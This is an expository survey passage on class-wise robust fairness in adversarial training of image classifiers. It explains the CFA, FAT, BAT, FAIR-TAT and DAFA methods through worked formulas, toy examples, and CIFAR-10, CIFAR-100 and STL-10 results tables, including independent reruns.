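### The budget rule

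Finding the best budget for each class by trial would take far too many training runs, so CFA estimates how hard a class is from the network's own progress. After every epoch, it sets the budget of class $k$ to

$$\varepsilon_k \leftarrow (\lambda_1 + t_k)\cdot\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the ordinary budget of 8/255, and $t_k$ is the training robust accuracy, the share of the class's attacked training images that the network classified correctly during the epoch. Training generates those images anyway, so the number is nearly free. The constant $\lambda_1$ keeps the budget from getting too small. (Zhi and colleagues describe CFA as using accuracy on a validation set, but the published algorithm uses training accuracy here and needs validation images only for weight averaging.)

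With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the value for PGD training, a class with 30% training robust accuracy gets a budget of 0.8 × 8/255 = 6.4/255. A class with 75% gets 10/255, and a class with 50% keeps the ordinary budget of 8/255. Budgets can range from 4/255 to 12/255. TRADES networks have higher training robust accuracy, so Wei and colleagues use $\lambda_1 = 0.3$ for them, which means a class keeps the ordinary budget at 70% accuracy.

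Each CFA update replaces the old budget, whereas each FRL update multiplies it. CFA has no target for how equal the classes should become, and its budgets stop changing once the training accuracies stop changing.

They settle because the rule feeds back on itself. The network's training accuracy on a class depends on the budget it trains with. If the budget is too small, the attacked images become easy, $t_k$ rises and the next budget is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a class's training robust accuracy is $t = 0.9 - 0.06e$, where $e$ is its budget in units of 1/255. Starting from the ordinary budget, the updates go as follows:

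1. At $e = 8$, the accuracy is 42%, and the new budget is 8 × (0.5 + 0.42) = 7.36.
2. At $e = 7.36$, the accuracy is about 46%, and the new budget is 7.67.
3. At $e = 7.67$, the accuracy is 44%, and the new budget is 7.52.

Each step leaves 48% of the previous error, with the opposite sign, so the budget converges to the solution of $e = 8(0.5 + 0.9 - 0.06e)$, which is $e \approx 7.6$, with a training accuracy of about 45%. If the accuracy fell by more than 12.5 points for each extra 1/255 of budget, the swings would grow instead.

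The feedback also narrows the gaps between classes' budgets. If an easier class scores 20 points higher than the first at every budget near 8/255, the rule without feedback would give it a budget 1.6/255 larger. With feedback, the easier class's budget settles at about 8.6/255, only 1.1/255 larger than the first's. In real networks, however, robust accuracy on the training data tends to rise as the network overfits, which would raise the budgets too.

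With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the budgets for bird, cat, deer and dog ended up below 8/255, and those for the easy classes ended up above it. Wei and colleagues also tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.3 to 0.7 with PGD training. Every value gave higher average and worst-class robust accuracy than ordinary PGD training, and 0.5 worked best.

They take this as a sign that the rule adjusts well by itself, but it also bears on whether hard classes need budgets below the ordinary 8/255. At $\lambda_1 = 0.7$, every class with more than 30% training robust accuracy trains with a budget above 8/255, and that could include some or all of the hard classes. The improvement may therefore depend more on hard classes having smaller budgets than the other classes, and less on those budgets being below 8/255.

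This formula is a sensible guess with one tunable constant, and none of the theorems leads to it. Zhi and colleagues make a related complaint that most class-specific methods set class weights by heuristics or intuition, with no theoretical guarantee.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues described most of these methods, including CFA, as different heuristic ways of reweighting the classes. That description seems to fit CFA's budgets only partly. Weaker attacks produce a smaller loss, so a smaller budget tends to give a hard class less influence on the network, whereas a method that reweights classes to help the weakest one would normally give that class more.

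### The rule for the stability penalty

With TRADES, CFA sets the regularization strength in the same way, from the same training accuracy:

$$\beta_k \leftarrow (\lambda_2 + t_k)\cdot\beta$$

With $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ and the usual β of 6, a class with 30% training robust accuracy gets a strength of 4.8, and a class with 75% gets 7.5. (The paper's pseudocode multiplies by ε instead of β. That must be a slip, since it would put every strength below 0.05 and all but remove the penalty.)

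CFA divides the loss by $1 + \beta_y$, so the weights on the clean loss and the stability penalty add up to 1 for every class. For the harder class, where $\beta_y$ is 4.8, the weights are 17% and 83%. For the easier class, where it is 7.5, they are 12% and 88%. The clean loss therefore has almost 50% more weight for the harder class. Without the division, the clean loss would have the same weight for both classes, and the harder class would only have a smaller penalty.

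Both rules relax the robustness requirement for the hard class, one by shrinking the perturbation budget and the other by reducing the penalty on prediction changes within that budget. FRL also increases the weight on clean loss for classes with many clean errors, so the two methods agree on the weighting but differ on the perturbation budget.

### Averaging only the fairer checkpoints

CFA's third part, which is unrelated to budgets, responds to Wei and colleagues' observation that a network's worst-class robust accuracy fluctuates during training even when its average is steady. Between epochs 101 and 120 of PGD training, worst-class accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while the average moved by less than 1. In the run they plot, the average peaked at 53.2% at epoch 108, when the worst class was at 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average was 52.6% and the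 worst class was at 28.1%.

Waiting two epochs raised the worst class's score by 4.6 points, more than the improvement many methods report, and lowered the average by 0.6. Swings of this size matter for every comparison in this field, because researchers who choose a checkpoint by its average alone can accidentally make a method look fair or unfair.

Weight averaging is a standard way to smooth out such swings. The usual version, an exponential moving average, updates the averaged parameters $\bar\theta$ after each epoch:

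$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

Wei and colleagues start averaging at epoch 50 with α = 0.85, so each new checkpoint enters the average with a weight of 15%, which shrinks by a factor of 0.85 with every later update. Their fairness-aware version skips the update if the worst class's robust accuracy on validation images is below 20%, so a checkpoint that does badly on cats never enters the average, though training still continues from it. With this change, the averaged network's worst-class accuracy moved by less than a point between neighbouring epochs.

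The filter is crude because the validation set is only 2% of the training images, or 100 per class on CIFAR-10. For a class with a true robust accuracy of 20%, sampling alone gives a standard error of 4 points, so chance decides many borderline cases. The 20% threshold also suits CIFAR-10 in particular. On a dataset where the worst class has robust accuracy close to zero, it would reject every checkpoint and need to be replaced.

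### Results on CIFAR-10 and larger datasets

CFA includes weight averaging, so a fair comparison is with versions of PGD training and TRADES that also use it. The table adds CFA to the CIFAR-10 comparison of FRL with PGD training and TRADES under AutoAttack. All columns except the last show results for the best checkpoint.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class | Robust, worst class, last checkpoint |
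|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.3% | 63.9% | 46.7% | 20.1% | 15.5% |
| PGD training, averaged | 81.9% | 61.6% | 49.6% | 21.3% | 18.1% |
| PGD training with CFA | 80.8% | 64.6% | 50.1% | 24.4% | 20.5% |
| TRADES | 82.3% | 67.8% | 48.3% | 21.7% | 18.5% |
| TRADES, averaged | 81.2% | 65.0% | 49.7% | 24.2% | 20.7% |
| TRADES with CFA | 80.4% | 66.2% | 50.1% | 26.5% | 21.5% |
| FRL, averaged | 83.6% | 69.5% | 46.1% | 25.6% | 24.5% |

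Compared with baselines that also use weight averaging, CFA raises accuracy on the worst class by 3.1 points under PGD training and 2.3 points under TRADES. The standard deviation between runs is 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the gains on this dataset are larger than the noise. Average robust accuracy rises by about half a point, and average clean accuracy falls by about one. The improvement in average robustness is much larger against the plain baselines (3.4 and 1.8 points), but most of it comes from ordinary weight averaging.

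The gains for the worst class come from the budgets, the regularization and the selective averaging together, since each helped when tested separately. The worst class also gained 2.6 points over an averaged baseline when Wei and colleagues added CFA to a method that adjusts the attack for each image.

The full method's clean accuracy on the worst class is 3.0 points higher than that of averaged PGD training and 1.2 points higher than that of averaged TRADES, which is roughly consistent with the two-class model. However, TRADES without averaging reaches 67.8%, which is higher than the full method.

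The comparison with FRL favors CFA less clearly than Wei and colleagues suggest. At the best checkpoint, TRADES with CFA beats averaged FRL by 4.0 points on average robust accuracy and 0.9 points on worst-class robust accuracy. At the last checkpoint, it is still 4.4 points ahead on average (49.3% against 44.9%), but FRL is 3.0 points ahead on the worst class. FRL also has higher clean accuracy on its worst class at the best checkpoint despite its larger budgets, probably because it puts extra weight on clean loss. On these figures, CFA is the better choice if training can be stopped at the right moment, but someone who can't do that and cares mainly about the weakest class has a reason to prefer FRL.

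Harder datasets leave less room for this kind of gain. Wei and colleagues also tested CFA on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and report that it improves overall robustness and fairness across their benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues later measured CFA's robust accuracy at 24.56% on average and 2.00% for its worst class, or about two of that class's 100 test images.

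## Letting the attack stop at the decision boundary

CFA measures how hard a class is and then sets its budget. Another approach sets the attack strength for each image by stopping the attack as soon as the network misclassifies that image. Networks usually misclassify cat images after a few small steps, so cats would get weaker training attacks than automobiles, even without a rule that sets strength by class. Methods of this kind can weaken the attack on a hard class much more than CFA does, and they tend to improve that class's clean accuracy without making it more robust.

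### A budget for each image

The idea began as a way to recover clean accuracy and was only later applied to differences between classes. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a network cannot be both accurate and robust to the same budget around every image. In one of their examples, the images within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 bird include some that look like a deer. A network that labels all of them "bird" will misclassify some real deer.

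Their method keeps a separate budget for every training image and updates it each epoch:

1. Attack the image with a budget slightly above its current one. If the network still answers correctly, raise the budget.
2. Otherwise, attack with the current budget. If the network answers correctly, keep it.
3. If that attack succeeds too, lower the budget.

Training starts with about ten epochs at a shared budget, because an untrained network misclassifies nearly every example, which would quickly shrink the budgets. When Balaji and colleagues left out this warm-up, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gained 2.4 points of clean accuracy but lost 3.1 points of robust accuracy.

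With the warm-up, clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 83.2% for PGD training, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.2%, compared with 42.4%. The results on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, show more clearly what the method gives up. Balaji and colleagues compared it with training at a fixed budget of 16/255, using a ResNet-50 and attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class:

| Test budget | Fixed training budget | Budget for each image |
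|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

The adaptive network is better against small perturbations and much worse against large ones. These results are averages over all classes, but the same tradeoff could occur within a class whose images mostly get small budgets.

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the distance $d$ from each image to the decision boundary. As *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) describes it, a correctly classified image adds $\max(0, d_{\max} - d)$ to the loss, so training pushes the boundary away until it is $d_{\max}$ from the image. Misclassified images add only an ordinary classification loss. Customized adversarial training, a related method from 2020, adjusts each image's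 label as well as its budget.

### Friendly adversarial training

In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) weaken the attack more simply. Their friendly adversarial training (FAT) keeps the shared budget but stops PGD τ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. With τ = 0, the attack ends at the first misclassification, and with τ equal to the maximum number of steps, it is ordinary PGD. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack runs for the maximum number of steps.

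The *effective budget*, meaning the largest change the attack makes, can then be far below the nominal one. With a step of 2/255 and τ = 0, an image that the network first misclassifies after two steps has moved by at most 4/255, and an image that it misclassifies from the start does not move at all.

Zhang and colleagues worry that a full attack pushes images far into another class's region, so that training has to fit attacked images of one class among clean images of another. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of an inner layer. A full 20-step attack mixed the two classes heavily, while an attack that stopped at the first misclassification left them mostly separate.

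They also give a theoretical argument. *Any* misclassified point within the budget counts as a robust error, so an upper bound on that error can use the lowest loss among the misclassified points, plus a small constant, instead of the highest loss. This bound is tighter than the usual one.

FAT has no class-specific rule, but it probably treats classes very differently. Attacks overturn far more correct predictions on cats than on automobiles, so early stopping would shorten most attacks on cats and leave most attacks on automobiles at full length. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks become longer as the network improves, like a curriculum that starts with easy exercises. But if a class stays easy to attack, its attacks stay short, and the network is trained little on the larger perturbations used in the test.

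### Balance Adversarial Training

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, adapted early stopping to reduce the gap between classes. They object that FRL helps weak classes by making strong ones worse, and trace the gap to two imbalances in the attack.

Classes differ in how many steps the attack needs. Sun and colleagues measured this on a PGD-trained ResNet-18, using very small steps of 0.4/255, and found that classes needing more steps also had higher robust accuracy. They conclude that easily attacked classes should get smaller perturbations, because a network has difficulty fitting excessive ones, and that hard-to-attack classes should get larger ones. CFA adjusts perturbations in the same direction.

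The other imbalance is that the network's wrong answers on attacked images cluster in a few classes. The classes that receive the most wrong answers tend to be the least robust.

Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) addresses both. For each training image $x$, it does the following:

1. Add a little random noise to the image.
2. If the network classifies the current point correctly, save it as $x_c$ and take one PGD step.
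3. Save the new point as $x_a$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network makes a mistake or the attack has taken ten steps.

If the attack succeeds, $x_c$ is the last correctly classified point and $x_a$ is the first misclassified one, so they lie one step apart on either side of the decision boundary. BAT then trains on both:

$$L(f_\theta(x_c), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_a)\big) + \alpha\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f_\theta(x_c)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f_\theta(x_a)\big)\Big]$$

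The first two terms are the TRADES loss with $x_c$ in place of the clean image and $x_a$ in place of a full-strength attack. In the last two terms, $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10%. These terms penalize the network for being confident near the boundary, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

At $x_c$, this has the same effect as label smoothing, a common technique that replaces the label "100% cat" with a less certain one. If α were 0.1, the combined loss at $x_c$ would be lowest when the network gave the correct class about 92% and each of the others about 0.9%. This is an indirect way to stop wrong answers from clustering, because BAT pushes every prediction near the boundary towards an even spread, while the wrong answers only need to be spread evenly over the classes when taken together.

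Sun and colleagues report the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 under PGD-20 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.6% | 68.6% | 47.1% | 18.8% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2% | 63.7% | 52.6% | 26.2% |
| FRL, weights and budgets | 84.9% | 72.5% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
| FAT | 87.5% | 72.2% | 48.5% | 16.8% |
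| BAT | 87.1% | 74.1% | 55.5% | 29.7% |

BAT has the best robust accuracy here, both on average and for the worst class, and nearly the best average clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the worst class's robust accuracy is 6%, compared with 3% under TRADES, a difference of three test images.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, stopping the attack at the decision boundary improved the worst class's clean accuracy, but that class became more robust only when BAT also used its two uniform terms to discourage confident predictions there. Without those terms, the worst class's robust accuracy was 26.1%, within a tenth of a point of TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 71.2%, 7.5 points above TRADES. Using the uniform terms with the standard TRADES points gave only 22.3% robust accuracy for the worst class.

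### What happened when others ran these methods

In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) reran BAT with its original code and tested it with adaptive auto attack. In *FAIR-TAT*, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024) also reran it and tested it with AutoAttack. Both groups found that BAT raises clean accuracy by about five points and lowers average robust accuracy, but does not make the worst class more robust.

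| Rerun on CIFAR-10 | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, TRADES, β = 6 | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, BAT | 87.2% | 74.0% | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, TRADES, β = 3 | 85.0% | 70.6% | 48.6% | 21.1% |
| Lee and colleagues, TRADES, β = 1 | 87.8% | 74.7% | 43.7% | 16.0% |
| Medi and colleagues, TRADES | 81.9% | 62.9% | 49.8% | 18.7% |
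| Medi and colleagues, BAT | 86.5% | 73.4% | 44.1% | 18.7% |

In the rerun by Lee and colleagues, the worst class under BAT gains 8.3 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.5 points of robust accuracy. The robust figures vary by about one point between runs, so the loss is probably real. Average boundary error rises from 32.2% to 41.3%.

BAT's results are close to those of ordinary TRADES with the regularization strength β reduced to 1, though BAT is about two points more robust on both measures. Setting β = 3 seems better than either, because it raises average clean accuracy by three points with almost no loss of robustness for the worst class. Weaker regularization therefore seems to achieve much of what BAT does, without a new attack.

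The stronger attacks don't seem to be the main reason for the difference from the original results. Medi and colleagues also tested with PGD, and BAT's worst-class accuracy was already below that of TRADES, at 22.1% against 24.3%. Switching to AutoAttack lowered BAT's worst-class accuracy by 3.4 points and TRADES's by 5.6. So the advantage that Sun and colleagues reported was already missing under the weaker attack. Differences in training or in the choice of checkpoint could be responsible.

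BAT does worse in the reruns on other datasets. Lee and colleagues found that the worst class's robust accuracy fell from 1.3% to 0.2% on CIFAR-100. On STL-10, which has ten classes and only 5,000 training images, it fell from 7.7% to 3.2%. Average clean accuracy on STL-10 also fell, from 61.1% to 59.1%, so weaker attacks do not always improve clean accuracy.

FAT also does little for the worst class. In the CFA experiments, Wei and colleagues measured worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 17.2% for FAT and 20.1% for PGD training at the best checkpoint, and at 14.8% and 15.5% at the last checkpoint. Medi and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction at the last checkpoint, with 16.0% for FAT and 15.4% for PGD training.

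These results don't fit well with a simple version of the argument for smaller budgets. Early stopping and CFA both give hard classes weaker attacks than easy classes, but CFA improves the worst class and early stopping alone does not. This may be because early stopping weakens attacks too much. CFA's formula for PGD training never sets a budget below 4/255, whereas early stopping can reduce the perturbation to zero. Wei and colleagues seem to share this concern, since they raised the base budget when they combined CFA with FAT so that attacks on hard classes would not be too weak.

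But CFA also raises the budgets of easy classes above the nominal 8/255, which early stopping can't do. And CFA gives every cat the same budget, while early stopping weakens the attack most on the cats nearest the decision boundary, whose predictions a test attack will flip first. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

### Aiming the attack at a chosen class

FAIR-TAT, which Medi and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025, weakens attacks in a different way. An ordinary PGD attack is untargeted: it raises the loss on the correct label and accepts whatever wrong answer comes out. FAIR-TAT trains on *targeted* attacks, which try to make the network give one particular wrong answer. A targeted attack is usually weaker at the same budget because its target may not be the nearest class. (The paper prints the targeted update with a plus sign, which would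 push the image away from the target. It should be a minus.)

FAIR-TAT chooses targets using a false positive score for each class, which is the class's share of all the network's wrong answers. If 250 of the network's 1,000 wrong answers are "cat", the score for "cat" is 0.25. The scores add up to 1, so the method uses them as probabilities to draw each image's target, excluding the correct class. Across several robust networks, Medi and colleagues found that "cat" had a high score, but so did "airplane", which is an easy class by robust accuracy.

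The aim is to train the network against its most common confusions, but it isn't obvious that this helps cats. If an attack pushes a dog towards "cat" and training labels the result "dog", the boundary between the two classes should move towards the cats. Cats may benefit more from the attacks on their own images. These attacks no longer take the shortest path out of the cat class, which often leads towards "dog", and sometimes aim at a distant class such as "airplane".

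In the supplement, Medi, Jung and Keuper compare targets drawn from the scores with targets drawn uniformly, using one budget for all classes and then CFA's budget formula. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One budget, untargeted | 84.0% | 66.4% | 45.6% | 16.9% |
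| One budget, uniform targets | 87.3% | 73.8% | 43.6% | 19.0% |
| One budget, targets by score | 87.3% | 73.2% | 43.5% | 17.7% |
| Class budgets, untargeted | 83.5% | 66.8% | 48.2% | 19.6% |
| Class budgets, uniform targets | 85.0% | 70.9% | 46.2% | 18.4% |
| Class budgets, targets by score | 85.5% | 71.3% | 46.6% | 19.7% |

With the same budget for every class, targeted attacks raise the worst class's clean accuracy by about seven points and lower average robust accuracy by two. Early stopping has a similar effect. The worst class may also become slightly more robust, but its robust accuracy varies by one to three points between runs. Choosing targets uniformly works at least as well as choosing them by score, so the benefit seems to come from targeting itself rather than from aiming at the confused classes.

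In the full method, class-specific budgets then raise average robust accuracy by about three points and the worst class's by two. Networks resist targeted attacks more easily, so CFA's formula sets larger budgets for them. Medi and colleagues show that budgets end up higher under FAIR-TAT than under CFA with untargeted attacks. The formula therefore also makes up for some of the weakness of the targeted attack, and smaller budgets for hard classes don't account for the whole gain.

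In the last row, FAIR-TAT does no better on the worst class under PGD than untargeted training with class budgets. It does better under AutoAttack. Over five runs with class budgets, worst-class accuracy was 18.7% with FAIR-TAT and 15.4% without it. With CFA's selective weight averaging, the figures were 24.8% and 19.3%, at almost the same average robust accuracy (47.0% and 47.4%). Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are targeted, which could explain part of the gain. They can't explain all of it, because Medi and colleagues also ran Square Attack, the AutoAttack component that uses no gradients, separately. Under that attack, FAIR-TAT improved worst-class accuracy by 7.3 points without the averaging.

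On CIFAR-100, adding FAIR-TAT to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy on the worst tenth of classes from 1.7% to 4.8%. But combining several ways of weakening the attack can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FAT with CFA reached 49.4% average accuracy and 22.6% worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding FAIR-TAT's targeted attacks lowered these figures to 44.3% and 22.1%.

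## The case for setting budgets by similarity between classes

FAIR-TAT uses the network's confusions between classes to choose attack targets, but sets each class's budget from that class's accuracy alone. DAFA uses the confusions to set the budgets. Lee and colleagues, who developed DAFA, argue that images from a hard class are mostly misclassified as a few similar classes, so any increase in the hard class's budget should be taken from the budgets of those classes. Cats then get a larger training budget, as under FRL, but dogs can get a smaller one than ships, even though ships are far easier to protect.

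### Hardness depends on the neighbouring classes

When an attack makes a robust network misclassify a cat, the network usually labels it as another animal. Zhi and colleagues found that the errors of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 under PGD-20 concentrate among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs.

A simple experiment suggests that these neighbours are what make cats hard. Lee and colleagues trained two networks with TRADES on five CIFAR-10 classes each. One had to tell cats from horses, deer, dogs and birds, and the other had to tell them from airplanes, ships, trucks and automobiles. The cat images were the same in both. Lee and colleagues found that "cat" had the lowest accuracy under attack of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. If cats were hard mainly because they vary so much in appearance, they should have been hard in both. (Part of the reversal probably comes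 from the vehicles, since trucks and automobiles also resemble each other and the cat was the odd one out.)

Lee and colleagues also trained two-class networks to distinguish birds from deer, horses or trucks. These three classes are about equally difficult when paired with one another, but they lie at increasing distances from birds in the network's internal representation. The further the other class was from birds, the better the network did on birds and the smaller the performance gap between the two classes, in both ordinary and adversarial training.

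Across all ten classes, they compared robust accuracy with two measurements from the last layer before the output. One was the average distance from a class's centre to the other nine centres. The other was the class's variance, meaning the average squared distance of its images from their own centre. Robust accuracy tracked the distance to other classes but showed no clear relation to variance. This fits poorly with the two-class model of Xu and colleagues, in which one class is harder because it has more variance.

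The comparison has only ten data points, and the distances come from the same kind of network whose accuracy they are meant to explain. A network that fails to separate cats from dogs will tend to place their centres close together, whatever the reason for the failure. The five-class experiment does not have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

Lee and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian classes like those of Xu and colleagues, the gap in error between a spread-out class and a compact one shrinks as the classes move apart. In the earlier illustration, with centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the robust errors were 4.7% and 3.1%. Moving the centres to (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), with nothing else changed, raises the errors to 14.6% and 9.0% and widens the gap from 1.6 to 5.7 points. An attack has much the same effect as moving the classes closer together, because it pushes each class's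 points towards the other.

### Which class should pay

With three or more classes, one can be the hardest even if all have the same variance. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three bell curves on a line, where the middle class is close to one neighbour and far from the other. Their drawing has no numbers, but suppose the middle class is centred at 0, the near one at 2 and the far one at −4, all with variance 1. The boundaries that minimise average error are halfway between neighbouring centres, at 1 and −2. The error is then 18.1% for the middle class, 15.9% for the near class and 2.3% for the far class.

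There are two ways to cut the middle class's error by 2 points:

- Move the boundary with the near class by 0.09, which costs that class 2.2 points.
- Move the boundary with the far class by 0.78, which costs that class 8.8 points.

Moving the near boundary corrects the middle class's errors with much less harm to the neighboring class's accuracy, because many of the middle class's points lie just beyond that boundary. Few of its errors fall on the far side, and moving the far boundary enough to correct them would misclassify many of the other class's points.

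This is a good argument about average accuracy but a weaker one about the worst class. After the move that is better for average accuracy, the near class has an error of 18.0% and becomes the worst class, so the worst-class error has barely changed. After the other move, the worst-class error is 16.1%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that taking from a neighbour may change which class is worst, though they saw a net gain in their experiments. In Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, robust error was 16 points lower for dogs than for cats, so it could rise by several points for dogs and still be lower than for cats.

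### Only the difference between budgets matters

To move a boundary away from the hard class, DAFA gives that class a larger training budget than its neighbours. The reason is easiest to see with two classes of equal variance. Put the hard class at +1 and its neighbour at −1, both with variance 1, and train with a budget of 0.5 for the hard class and 0.3 for the neighbour:

1. The strongest attack moves every point towards the other class by the full budget. The hard class's centre moves from 1 to 0.5, and the neighbour's moves from −1 to −0.7.
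2. The boundary with the lowest error on these attacked points lies halfway between the shifted centres, at (0.5 − 0.7)/2 = −0.1.
3. At a test budget of 0.4 for both classes, the test attack moves the centres to 0.6 and −0.6. The hard class's centre is then 0.7 from the boundary, and the neighbour's is 0.5 from it.
4. The robust errors are therefore Φ(−0.7) = 24.2% for the hard class and Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% for the neighbour, with Φ as in CFA's two-class model.

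With equal training budgets, the boundary would be at 0 and both errors would be Φ(−0.6) = 27.4%. The hard class thus gains 3.2 points and the neighbour loses 3.4. Clean error moves the same way, from 15.9% for both classes to 13.6% for the hard class and 18.4% for its neighbour. (Lee and colleagues' wording of the theorem has this backwards, with the larger budget *raising* a class's clean error. Their formula and proof give the result above.)

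In general, the boundary lies at half the neighbour's budget minus half the hard class's. Training at 0.3 and 0.1 therefore gives the same classifier as training at 0.5 and 0.3, even though the hard class's budget is now below the test budget. Taking 0.1 from the neighbour helps the hard class as much as giving it an extra 0.1. The model thus supports a larger *relative* budget for the hard class, but gives no basis for choosing the overall level.

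Lee and colleagues checked the prediction on real images by training TRADES networks to tell birds from cats, with a different budget for each class. They then attacked both classes at 6/255. The class with the larger training budget did better both on clean images and under attack.

### The weight rule

DAFA needs a measure of how similar two classes are, and the network supplies one. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the network assigns to class $j$ when it sees attacked training images of class $i$. A large $p_{\text{cat}}(\text{dog})$ means that attacked cats look like dogs to the network, and a small $p_{\text{cat}}(\text{cat})$ means that cats are hard. Each class starts with a weight of 1, and for every pair of classes, DAFA moves some weight from the easier class to the harder one:

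$$w_i = 1 + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} \begin{cases} \;\;\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j) & \text{if } p_i(i) < p_j(j) \\ -\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i) & \text{if } p_i(i) > p_j(j) \end{cases}$$

The amount moved from an easy class to a hard one is the probability that the model mistakes the hard class for the easy one, multiplied by the probability that it classifies the easy class correctly and by a constant λ that sets the overall scale. Because of the second probability, more is taken from the easier of two equally similar classes, which Lee and colleagues found worked better.

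Here is the rule with λ = 1 and three classes with invented probabilities:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted ship | Weight | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 11.1/255 |
| Dog | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.745 | 6.0/255 |
| Ship | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.865 | 6.9/255 |

Cat is harder than dog, so 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 moves from dog to cat. From ship, 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 moves to cat and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 moves to dog. Cat therefore ends at 1 + 0.30 + 0.09 = 1.39, dog at 1 − 0.30 + 0.045 = 0.745, and ship at 1 − 0.09 − 0.045 = 0.865.

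Ship is the easiest class, but dog gets the smallest budget because cats are most often mistaken for dogs. A rule based only on accuracy could not produce this order. If CFA's rule for TRADES treated the same three probabilities of a correct answer as training accuracies, it would give cat 5.6/255, dog 7.2/255 and ship 9.6/255.

The three weights still add up to 3, so DAFA redistributes the total budget without increasing it. In principle a very easy class that resembles many hard ones could get a negative weight, so Lee and colleagues clip the weights to keep them above zero.

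The argument for DAFA's rule concerns the boundary between two particular classes, but a class's budget affects all of its boundaries at once. In the example, cat's budget is 5.2/255 larger than dog's, but it is also 4.2/255 larger than ship's, although the network rarely mistakes cats for ships. Ship's budget is even about 1/255 larger than dog's. DAFA therefore also affects boundaries where there was little to gain.

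### The loss, and why β stays the same

The weight enters the TRADES loss in two places:

$$w_y\,L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le w_y\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

A hard class gets more weight on its clean loss and a larger budget. Lee and colleagues considered weighting the stability penalty by class too, but decided against it because Wei and colleagues had found that a large penalty weight, β, lowers clean accuracy and does little to improve a hard class's robustness. Lee and colleagues got similar results in their own runs.

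DAFA leaves β fixed but still changes how strongly each class is regularized, because this depends on the size of the stability penalty relative to the clean loss, and DAFA changes the clean loss. With the usual β of 6, the ratio in the example is 6/1.39 = 4.3 for cat, 8.1 for dog and 6.9 for ship. By this measure, DAFA regularizes its hardest class least, as CFA does. The two methods set different budgets for the hard class, but their balance between clean accuracy and stability is much closer than their descriptions suggest. DAFA's larger budget for that class somewhat offsets the lower ratio, since a stronger attack tends to produce a larger penalty.

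DAFA computes the weights once, after a warm-up of 70 epochs with ordinary TRADES, and keeps them for the remaining 40. This adds almost no computation, because training has already produced the attacked images and predicted probabilities. The length of the warm-up hardly matters, as worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 29.3% and 30.6% with warm-ups of 10 to 90 epochs. A 90-epoch warm-up leaves only 20 epochs of training with the new weights, so they can apparently change a nearly finished network quite quickly.

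### Results on three datasets

Lee and colleagues compared DAFA with FRL, CFA and worst-class adversarial training (Li and Liu, 2023, *WAT*), which changes only the loss weights and leaves the budgets fixed. After each epoch, it makes each class's weight proportional to the exponential of that class's accumulated validation loss, so a class whose loss stays high soon dominates training. The average loss over all classes receives a weight by the same rule, which keeps the method from ignoring the average completely.

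The table shows average and then worst-class robust accuracy at 8/255 under adaptive auto attack. All five methods use a ResNet-18 and the same training schedule.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8% / 21.3% | 25.6% / 1.3% | 31.4% / 7.7% |
| FRL | 47.6% / 26.5% | 24.4% / 1.3% | 28.3% / 8.5% |
| CFA | 48.3% / 27.0% | 24.7% / 1.1% | 31.4% / 7.9% |
| WAT | 47.0% / 28.8% | 23.7% / 1.9% | 28.5% / 7.9% |
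| DAFA | 49.1% / 30.5% | 25.1% / 2.3% | 30.0% / 10.7% |

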